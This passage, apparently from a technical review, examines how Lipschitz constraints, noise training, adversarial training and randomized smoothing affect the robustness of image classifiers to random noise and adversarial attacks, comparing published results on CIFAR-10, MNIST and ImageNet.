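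A tester can avoid the problem by estimating ḡ as the average margin over noisy copies of the input. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, 1,000 copies usually give ḡ to within about 0.01. The bound then gives an upper limit on error rates that are too low to measure by counting errors in 1,000 copies. Without an estimate of ḡ, a Lipschitz bound guarantees that the margin is stable under noise, but not that it is positive.

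### Noise errors and nearby adversarial inputs

The formula for a flat boundary also works in reverse. If a linear classifier makes errors on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, its boundary lies at a distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples are no closer than a model's error rate under noise should lead one to expect. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies a decision boundary 0.23 away from the clean input. In three dimensions, that would be slightly farther away than a typical noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 24 times as far away as the boundary, so a network that seems to tolerate large random changes can still fail under a tiny chosen one.

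To test whether neural networks follow this pattern, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified each test image 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained conventionally or on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

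Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise the models tolerated and the distance to the nearest error, so the two kinds of robustness tend to rise together. Training on noise had the greater effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the greater effect on distance.

The linear prediction can fail for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when the attack could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

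Ford and colleagues also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At σ = 0.1, for instance, the typical noisy copy can be more than 0.5 from the nearest error only if μ is below about one in 3.5 million. Five networks they tested were close to the bound for their error rates.

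The theorem concerns the distance from noisy copies, not from the clean image. A low error rate under noise also cannot prove that a network resists attacks, because an attacker could easily reach a small region of errors right next to the clean image, while random noise would almost never land in it. The error rate may still be informative in practice, since Ford and colleagues report that tests on corrupted images distinguished successful defences from ones that merely made gradients vanish.

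These findings suggest that if Lipschitz control doubles the distance to the decision boundary and the boundary stays nearly flat, the network should tolerate twice the σ at the same error rate. The networks in Ford and colleagues' comparison had no Lipschitz control, so testing this prediction requires separate experiments.

### Lipschitz training without added noise

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, tested a small MNIST network on noise absent from its training data. The network takes digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels and has one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons. They trained one version conventionally, one with a penalty on the squared weights, and one with a penalty on an upper bound for the network's Lipschitz constant.

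This upper bound is tighter than the product of the layers' spectral norms because it also accounts for the slope of tanh, which always lies between 0 and 1. Training alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the classification loss and solving a matrix optimisation problem that lowers the bound while keeping a second copy of the weights close to the first.

Pauli and colleagues also found an error in the most accurate variant of LipSDP, the method they built on. That variant accepts bounds arbitrarily close to zero for a tiny network that approximates a cosine, even though such a network has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. They used a more restricted version, which avoids the error.

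| MNIST network | Lipschitz bound | Clean accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy loss | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 96.6 | 96.65 | 0.09 | 56 |
| Weight penalty | 9.49 | 90.58 | 0.26 | 57 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 8.74 | 96.45 | 0.20 | 2,566 |

The Lipschitz penalty lowered the bound by a factor of 11 and clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. The weight penalty produced a similar bound but lowered accuracy by 6 points. However, the higher loss suggests that the network with the Lipschitz penalty also has smaller margins, so part of the reduction in the bound probably comes from smaller scores.

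Pauli and colleagues added Gaussian noise and uniform noise to the test images. The Lipschitz penalty gave an advantage when the Gaussian noise had a low standard deviation or the uniform noise had a narrow range, but the advantage did not clearly extend to stronger noise. They graph the results without stating the accuracies.

The flat-boundary formula would predict this pattern. Doubling the distance to the boundary cuts the error rate from 16% to 2% when σ equals the original distance, but only from 46% to 42% when σ is ten times as large. Very strong noise removes most of the image information available to any network, so a somewhat more distant boundary makes little difference.

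This is useful evidence because Pauli and colleagues trained without noise, but the network is tiny and they report only one set of results for it. They also used a penalty rather than their paper's second procedure, which guarantees a chosen bound throughout training. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues tested clipped ensembles, which gained about 15 points on random noise. Their result is stronger evidence that the benefit extends to deeper networks.

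### Lipschitz penalties computed from noisy images

Several methods estimate a network's sensitivity by comparing its outputs on an image and a noisy copy. Usama and Chang (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_train to each training image x to make a copy x̄. They calculate

k(x) = ‖f(x̄) − f(x)‖ / ‖x̄ − x‖

and add a penalty of β · max(0, k(x) − Lₙ) to the loss, where Lₙ is the target and β sets the strength of the penalty.

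The penalty is presented as different from data augmentation because the network never has to classify the noisy copies. But it still trains the network to give a noisy copy almost the same output as the clean image. A test with Gaussian noise therefore measures something very close to what the network was trained to do, so it is not an independent check.

The target Lₙ is not a Lipschitz constant either, because a random direction is usually not the steepest one. With σ_train = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the two images being compared are about 14 apart in L2 distance, so their outputs can be similar even if the scores rise and fall sharply between them.

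Usama and Chang offer a theorem to support the method, but the theorem assumes that the network is Lipschitz and always outputs exactly one of the labels. Only a network that gives every input the same label satisfies both assumptions.

The measured gains are nonetheless large. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Every penalised version uses β = 10 and Lₙ = 0.1.

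| Noise in training (σ_train) | Clean | Test noise σ = 0.3 | Test noise σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional) | 92.8 | 38.3 | 18.0 |
| 0.05 | 93.0 | 42.1 | 21.6 |
| 0.25 | 89.0 | 57.9 | 25.8 |
| 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.4 | 45.5 |

Stronger noise in training nearly doubled accuracy at σ = 0.3 and reduced clean accuracy by 8 points. The benefit was unreliable with weak training noise. Usama and Chang tried six combinations of β and Lₙ at σ_train = 0.05, and four did worse than conventional training at σ = 0.3. On PreResNet-20, a related architecture, five of the six did better.

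The strength of the training noise mattered more than the target Lipschitz constant, Lₙ. At σ_train = 0.25, lowering Lₙ from 0.1 to 0.01 improved accuracy under noise of σ = 0.3 in only two of six comparisons across the two architectures. If the gains came from a smaller Lipschitz constant, one would expect the tighter target to help more consistently. In Usama and Chang's sensitivity analysis, changing σ_train also had the largest effect.

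The method also improved accuracy under noise on other image sets. On MNIST, a small convolutional network's accuracy at σ = 1 rose from 65% to as much as 78%, and its clean accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, one setting raised accuracy at σ = 0.3 from 50.7% to 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.4% to 78.9%. The networks in both cases were trained with a penalty on Gaussian noise, so these results do not show how they would handle other disturbances.

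Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021) try to find steeper parts of the function with CLIP (Cheap Lipschitz Training), which is unrelated to the image-and-text model of the same name. The method starts with 6,000 images set aside from the training data and a noisy copy of each. At every training step, it moves both images in each pair to increase the ratio of the difference between their outputs to the distance between them, then adds a penalty on the largest ratio to the loss.

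Every pair starts as an image and its noisy copy, so a Gaussian test is not fully independent here either. It is more independent than in Usama and Chang's experiments, because the search then moves the pairs away from those starting points.

The program adjusts the strength of the penalty to reach a chosen accuracy on the training images, so the method can be compared with weight regularisation at the same target. Bungert and colleagues tested the networks on Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and on white-box PGD with an L2 limit of 2. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The number after each method is its target training accuracy, and all results are percentages.

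| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST noise | MNIST PGD | Fashion clean | Fashion noise | Fashion PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 89.8 | 71.8 | 25.3 | 92.0 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| Weights, 95 | 89.0 | 71.4 | 25.4 | 91.2 | 26.9 | 3.5 |
| Weights, 90 | 89.7 | 71.9 | 24.8 | 89.6 | 28.1 | 6.0 |
| Weights, 85 | 87.2 | 72.3 | 24.9 | 85.4 | 34.2 | 10.2 |
| CLIP, 95 | 90.7 | 70.3 | 24.4 | 91.9 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
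| CLIP, 90 | 91.6 | 78.0 | 36.2 | 88.9 | 23.3 | 13.0 |
| CLIP, 85 | 87.2 | 74.5 | 37.7 | 83.1 | 31.9 | 14.9 |

On MNIST, CLIP with a target of 90% improved accuracy by 6 points under noise and 11 under PGD, but a target of 95% slightly lowered both. On Fashion-MNIST, CLIP raised accuracy under PGD at every target, but at targets of 95% and 90% it was less accurate under noise than the conventional network. At every target, it was also 2 to 7 points less accurate under noise than weight regularisation. Bungert and colleagues describe their method as "slightly more prone to noise" on this dataset, which understates the difference at the 95% target.

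On Fashion-MNIST, a Lipschitz penalty improved robustness to an attack but reduced robustness to noise. The choice of model may have contributed, because Bungert and colleagues kept the version of each network that had the highest accuracy under PGD during training, which favours robustness to PGD over robustness to noise. The noise was also very strong, with a length of about 28, fourteen times the limit of the attack. Accuracy under it therefore depends on the scores far from the clean image, where CLIP may have had little influence.

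### Noise in training and attacks in testing

Noise-based penalties can also be tested against attacks, which were not part of the training. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use one with a classifier that compares each image to stored examples, called prototypes. A neural network φ converts the image to a shorter list of numbers, its embedding, and the classifier chooses the class of the nearest prototype. If w⁺ is the nearest prototype of the correct class and w⁻ the nearest of any other class, the classification cannot change while the embedding moves by less than

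½ · (‖φ(x) − φ(w⁻)‖ − ‖φ(x) − φ(w⁺)‖).

If φ has Lipschitz constant L, dividing this distance by L gives a certified radius for the image itself.

During training, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each image and penalise the embedding φ when the distance between the embeddings of the two versions is more than 0.032 times the distance between the images. The penalty does not guarantee that this target is met, and by the end of training 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded it. The average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, but the largest ratio in any direction could be much higher, reaching roughly 4.5 (√3072 times the average) if the embedding is nearly linear over the sampled distance. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness they measured as empirical and not certified.

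On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ limit of 0.20, while the accuracy of every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average L2 perturbation of 2.93 to change the prototype classifier's predictions with the penalty, compared with 1.57 without it. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.194 in both cases. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, the average was 0.414 with the penalty and 0.387 without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

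The penalty reduced clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST. With an ordinary linear classifier on top of the embedding, it reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 points on Imagenette. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 made violations less common but lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 76% to 31%.

Khan and colleagues ran PGD from a single random start and did not use AutoAttack, so the MNIST gains may be overstated. They also report that in their early experiments the attack was mistakenly set to maximize the Lipschitz penalty as well as the classification loss. This weakened the attack and made the networks look much more robust than they were.

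The method was not tested under random noise. It might well improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, given Usama and Chang's results with a similar penalty, but the attack results cannot establish this. They also do not show that training on noise reliably protects against attacks, since the large gains appeared only on MNIST.

### Corruption benchmarks

Usama and Chang argue that Gaussian noise can stand in for realistic distortions because any mild distortion adds something small to the image. The premise is true, but the argument about harmless directions also requires what is added to be random and independent across pixels. A change in brightness is neither independent across pixels nor spread over many directions.

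Suppose a camera error adds the same random number, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The typical length of the change is again about 5.5, but all of it lies along one direction. The concentration bound used σ = 0.1 for independent noise, and the corresponding value here is 5.5. With L = 1 and an average margin of 0.6, the bound no longer guarantees that almost every draw is free of error. Whether the network keeps its prediction depends on how sensitive it is to changes in brightness.

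CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply several kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to standard test images, each at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers evaluate adversarial defences on ImageNet-C or similar benchmarks, and noted that few did so. Pauli, Bungert, Usama and Khan and their respective co-authors used neither benchmark. They trained their classifiers on images or, in one small example, on points in a plane, so their results do not show how Lipschitz training affects robustness to noise in sound, text or sensor readings.

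Corruption benchmarks measure average accuracy under changes that are often large, whereas Lipschitz continuity concerns worst-case sensitivity to small changes, according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025). Good results on one may not carry over to the other. For example, the clipped ensembles did better under random noise but worse in fog.

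## Whether the Lipschitz bound itself causes the gain

A constrained network that resists attacks better than a conventional one usually differs from it in more than its Lipschitz constant. The two may also differ in loss function, clean accuracy, layers and overall strength of regularisation, any of which could explain part of the gain. Isolating the constant's effect requires changing it while keeping everything else the same.

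### What changes along with L

The table gives a control for each difference and the experiment described earlier that comes closest to running it.

| What else changes | Control | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and margin | Keep the loss and remove only the constraint, then keep the constraint and change only the loss | Qian and Wegman removed the parts of their design one at a time; Béthune and colleagues varied τ under a fixed bound |
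| Clean accuracy | Tune both networks to the same clean accuracy | Bungert and colleagues gave two penalties the same target for training accuracy |
| Regularisation in general | Replace the constraint with weight decay, early stopping or another learning rate, tuned just as carefully | Bungert and colleagues, and Pauli and colleagues, tested penalties on the weights |
| Architecture and normalisation | Use the same layers with unrestricted weights | Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues trained conventional and clipped networks both with and without batch normalisation |

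None of these experiments applied all four controls at once.

The effect of the loss is the hardest to separate from that of the Lipschitz bound L. Training depends only on the product of L and τ, the multiplier in the loss, so an experiment can measure the effect of limiting that product but cannot attribute the gain to L alone. Qian and Wegman's MNIST network also needed both the constraint and the loss term that rewards margins to reach its full robustness.

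Bungert and colleagues' results include one comparison at equal clean accuracy. With a training target of 85%, their Lipschitz penalty and their weight penalty both gave 87.2% clean accuracy on MNIST, but the network with the Lipschitz penalty was about 13 points more accurate under PGD and 2 points more accurate under noise. The Lipschitz penalty therefore protected against white-box attacks more than ordinary regularisation did. However, Bungert and colleagues used small networks, selected each one for its accuracy under PGD, and ran no black-box attack.

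Differences in normalisation layers can reverse a comparison's conclusion. In Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues' ResNet-18 ensembles, clipping lowered the transfer rate both with and without batch normalisation. But someone who compared the clipped ensemble without batch normalisation (73.6%) to the conventional one with it (69.7%) would conclude that clipping makes attacks transfer more easily.

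### How far the learning rate moves robustness

Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained undefended ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied four ordinary settings one at a time, including the learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each update. Their transfer attack used ten surrogates with various architectures, all trained with default settings. Their query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. Each attack had an L∞ limit of 8/255 and ran on 1,000 test images. The table gives percentages for a single network.

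| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.0004 | 85 | 41 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

With no added defence or Lipschitz bound, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48% but halved accuracy under the query attack. The trade-off was worse on ImageNet, where lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20% but reduced accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

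Weaker weight decay also improved resistance to transfer attacks. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for Lipschitz constraints, since weight decay mildly constrains the network by keeping its weights small.

Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite responses to curvature, which they measure as the fastest rate at which the loss gradient changes with the input. Higher learning rates produce models with less curvature, so a query attack needs a larger perturbation to change the label. But conventional surrogates also have fairly low curvature, so their gradients resemble the target's and their perturbations transfer well. A low learning rate produces a more curved target that resembles the surrogates less.

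The supporting proposition, that an upper limit on the chance of transfer falls as the target's curvature rises, is weaker than it looks. In its formula, higher curvature raises the limit if the similarity between the models' gradients stays the same, so the proposition holds only when similarity drops enough to compensate. Zimmer and Karame do report measurements in which stronger regularisation went with more similar gradients.

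The budget of 500 queries is also only a tenth of AutoAttack's, and a conventional network that keeps 26% accuracy at 8/255 after 500 queries would probably lose most of it in a longer search. An attacker could also train surrogates at a low learning rate to match the target, just as they can clip a surrogate to match a clipped target. Zimmer and Karame's formula defines robust accuracy as the share of images whose predicted class does not change, so it would not count clean errors against a network.

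Curvature is not the same as L, and the study included no Lipschitz-constrained network, but it matters here because the effect was large. Changing the learning rate alone changed accuracy under transfer attack by 48 points. In Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues' experiments, which used a different attack and a different measure, clipping lowered the transfer rate from conventional surrogates by about 20 points. If a constrained network trains best at a lower learning rate than a conventional one, researchers comparing the two could credit the constraint with a gain that comes from the optimiser.

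Some changes improved resistance to both transfer and query attacks. Zimmer and Karame split the training data among seven networks and averaged their scores. At the default learning rate, this ensemble had 86% accuracy on clean inputs, 63% under transfer attacks and 41% under query attacks. A single network trained at a learning rate of 0.0008 had about the same clean accuracy, but 39% accuracy under transfer attacks and 21% under query attacks.

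They also searched 100 combinations of settings for the best compromise. The network they chose had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Adversarial training had nearly the same clean accuracy, 86%, but kept 69% under transfer and 68% under queries. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model. The tuned networks stopped after an average of 41 passes through the data, which doesn't include the compute used for the search.

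### Black-box attacks on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training sets no Lipschitz bound, so its results show how much black-box robustness a network can gain without one. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one trained conventionally and one adversarially. Nine were transfer attacks, two used only queries, and two combined queries with surrogates. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, eleven of the 13 changed more than 40% of the conventional network's predictions, and the best changed about 90%. No attack changed as many as 17% of the adversarially trained network's predictions.

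They then attacked nine defended models from RobustBench. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of four attacks on five of these models. LGV is a transfer attack that collects many slightly different versions of one surrogate, and TREMBA uses surrogates to narrow its search before it queries the target. The last two models had much more pre-training and data augmentation than the others.

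| Adversarially trained target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Attacks transferred from conventional surrogates almost never succeeded, even against the smallest of these networks, so strong resistance to such attacks does not require a Lipschitz bound. AutoAttack still succeeded far more often than any black-box attack, which shows that adversarial inputs still existed despite the low transfer rates.

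The choice of surrogate mattered here, as it did for clipped networks. Against robust targets, adversarially trained surrogates raised success rates by 6.4 points on average. The success rate of BASES, which reweights a group of surrogates after each query, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L. Attacks thus transfer better between similarly trained models whether or not L is bounded, so the effect that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues found may not be specific to Lipschitz control.

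Similarity to the surrogate model can also weaken a defence. One of the nine models combined a robust network with a conventional one. It ranked second under AutoAttack, but several black-box attacks were more successful against it than against models with ordinary adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the conventional half makes it vulnerable to attacks crafted on conventional surrogates.

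Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates succeeded against conventional targets less often than attacks from conventional surrogates, by an average of 35 points. Croce and colleagues had found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where attacks transferred least well from robust to conventional networks, under both FGSM and ten-step PGD and in both norms. In Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues' tests, however, attacks from clipped surrogates transferred to conventional targets slightly more often than attacks from conventional surrogates.

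Part of this difference may come from the measure, because a transfer rate excludes attacks that fail on the surrogate. But Wu and colleagues counted all attacks, and their Lipschitz-regularised models, which had little robustness, were still much better surrogates than conventional models. Mild smoothing may improve a surrogate, while strong adversarial training may make it too different from a conventional target.

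### Sensitivity near the data

Adversarial training may still work partly by doing locally what a Lipschitz constraint does everywhere. Croce and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench. For each of 256 images, they searched within an L∞ distance of 8/255 for the two points x₁ and x₂ that gave the largest value of

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₁ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. They averaged these values to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, first for the whole network and then for the part of it up to each layer.

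Among models with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, the conventionally trained one was the most sensitive at every layer. Across a wider set of architectures, models with lower estimated sensitivity at the output tended to have higher robust accuracy.

The size of the scores could explain some of this. Croce and colleagues found that most of the models with L∞ adversarial training were underconfident, meaning their scores were too small for their accuracy. Smaller scores lower L without moving a decision boundary. To remove this effect, they repeated the measurement after rescaling every output vector to length 1.

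Before rescaling, two of the most robust models were among the most sensitive in their middle layers, possibly because they used a different activation function. After rescaling, the sensitivities of all the robust models were of the same order of magnitude at every layer. The raw sensitivity of a middle layer is therefore a poor guide to robustness, although most constrained networks obtain their bound by limiting each layer's sensitivity.

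Training on noisy images can also reduce local sensitivity without a useful global bound. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared a conventional architecture, ResNet-110, with LiResNet, which has a Lipschitz penalty. They searched within an L2 distance of 0.15 of each image for the steepest change.

| Network | Noise in training (σ) | Estimated local constant | Product of layer bounds |
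|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

At σ = 1, ResNet-110 had a lower estimated local Lipschitz constant than LiResNet had at σ = 0.5, although its product bound was about 20 billion times as large. Noise had cut ResNet-110's estimate by a factor of 62, while its product bound rose more than fivefold. The estimates come from a search, so the true local constants may be higher. Delattre and colleagues also did not report margins or accuracy under attack for each row, and a low constant protects an image only if the margin is large in comparison.

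Low sensitivity near the data should help regardless of how a network was trained, because the margin certificate based on a local constant holds for any network. Low local sensitivity could therefore plausibly explain resistance to white-box and query attacks across training methods, and this fits the measurements on both adversarially trained and noise-trained networks. It explains resistance to transfer attacks less well, because those attacks also depend on how closely the target's gradients align with the surrogate's, and Zimmer and Karame's less smooth networks resisted them better. A stricter test would compare constrained, adversarially trained and noise-trained networks with the same ratio of margin to local constant around each image. Any remaining difference in accuracy under the same attacks would need another explanation.

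### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound from its majority vote over noisy copies of an image, without restricting the layers at all. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, then

certified L2 radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used for noise errors earlier. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or 0.73. A common simplification replaces p₂ with its largest possible value, 1 − p₁. The radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), which gives 0.64 here.

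Averaging over noisy copies keeps the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(p₁) at or below 1/σ, however sensitive the underlying network is. More noise lowers this bound but obscures the image, so the network usually needs training on noisy images to classify the copies correctly. Training and averaging are separate steps, so an experimenter can attack the same trained network with and without averaging. This makes smoothing a useful control, because only the noise and the vote differ between the two cases.

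Delattre and colleagues came close to such a test with a noise-trained LiResNet on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD was well above the accuracy certified by the usual smoothing radius, and a radius that also used an estimate of the network's local Lipschitz constant narrowed the gap. They conclude that ignoring local smoothness explains part of the difference between certified and measured robustness. The adjusted radius is only an approximation, because nobody had proved that the local estimate was an upper bound. They acknowledge that attacking the smoothed classifier directly would probably have given lower accuracies.

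Smoothing takes a lot of computation because nobody can compute p₁ exactly. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way would take 100 million passes through the network, while a Lipschitz-constrained network would need 10,000. To save time, they tested 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet.

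The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the strongest bound at that level of risk is p₁ ≥ 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993. The simplified formula then gives a maximum radius of about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to about 3.8σ.

Data augmentation can also improve robustness to ordinary noise, and it takes less computation than a Lipschitz constraint, though it provides no certificate. In the 2021 version of RobustBench, a conventional network had 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while a smaller network trained partly on Gaussian noise had 85.0%. Networks trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image, had about 89%, with clean accuracy at least as high as the conventional network's. The benchmark includes several kinds of noise, so the network trained on Gaussian noise was tested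 partly on distortions similar to those in its training. Still, a Lipschitz method meant to improve robustness to noise should be compared with augmentation as well as with plain training.

### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 with a method called MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench. It classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The 75.28% figure is the higher of the published results, slightly above the 74% that Brau and colleagues give.

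LipNeXt's best certified accuracy is higher, at 81.7%, but it covers only L2 perturbations up to 0.14, and an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length more than twelve times that. A better attack could also lower the 75.28%, whereas the 81.7% is a guaranteed minimum at its radius if the certificates are sound.

Results are easier to compare when they use the same norm and similar perturbation sizes. In RobustBench's 2021 list, the best model at an L2 distance of 0.5 had 95.7% clean accuracy and 82.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The largest LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at 0.42. The gap of more than 26 points between AutoAttack accuracy and certified accuracy combines any real difference between the networks with the difference between withstanding an attack and being proven robust. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt at 0.5 would remove the difference in method.

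Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with conventional networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower for models trained against L∞ attacks and 3.5 points lower for models trained against L2 attacks. With exact architecture matches only, the losses were 7.9 and 4.0 points. Losing some clean accuracy therefore does not by itself put a Lipschitz-constrained network at a disadvantage to an adversarially trained one.

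### Two different comparisons

A constrained network can be more robust than a conventional one without the constraint being the best way to make a network robust. Under a strong white-box attack at an L2 distance of 0.5 or an L∞ limit of 8/255, a conventional network's accuracy is usually close to zero, so almost any working defence will improve on it. Comparisons under transfer attacks also need to account for the conventional network's learning rate, because a network trained at a low rate resists these attacks much better than one trained at the default.

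A comparison with other defences has to match compute and clean accuracy, though clean accuracy need not match when one network is both more accurate on clean images and more robust. In Gai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 beat SOC+ both on clean images and under AutoAttack. But that result concerns two particular networks, and Gai and colleagues did not match the networks' training budgets.

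Differences in training compute can bias the comparison in either direction. Ten-step PGD training needs about eleven gradient computations per weight update, where ordinary training needs one. A Lipschitz constraint avoids the search for adversarial examples but adds the work of controlling every layer. Some methods are slow, and training with Pauli and colleagues' penalty took 46 times as long as conventional training even on a tiny network. A fair budget would include tuning as well as the final training run, and would count any synthetic images as a resource.

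Certifying a prediction also takes less computation with a Lipschitz-constrained network than with an adversarially trained one. Both classify an image in one pass, but only the constrained network returns a certificate with the answer. Getting a guarantee for an adversarially trained network requires either smoothing, which takes thousands of passes, or formal verification. Brau and colleagues explain that a verifier encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints and gives it to a solver. Verification can certify a network without making it more robust. For ordinary ReLU networks, however, complete verification is NP-complete, and Brau and colleagues consider even the faster approximate verifiers too slow for real-time use.
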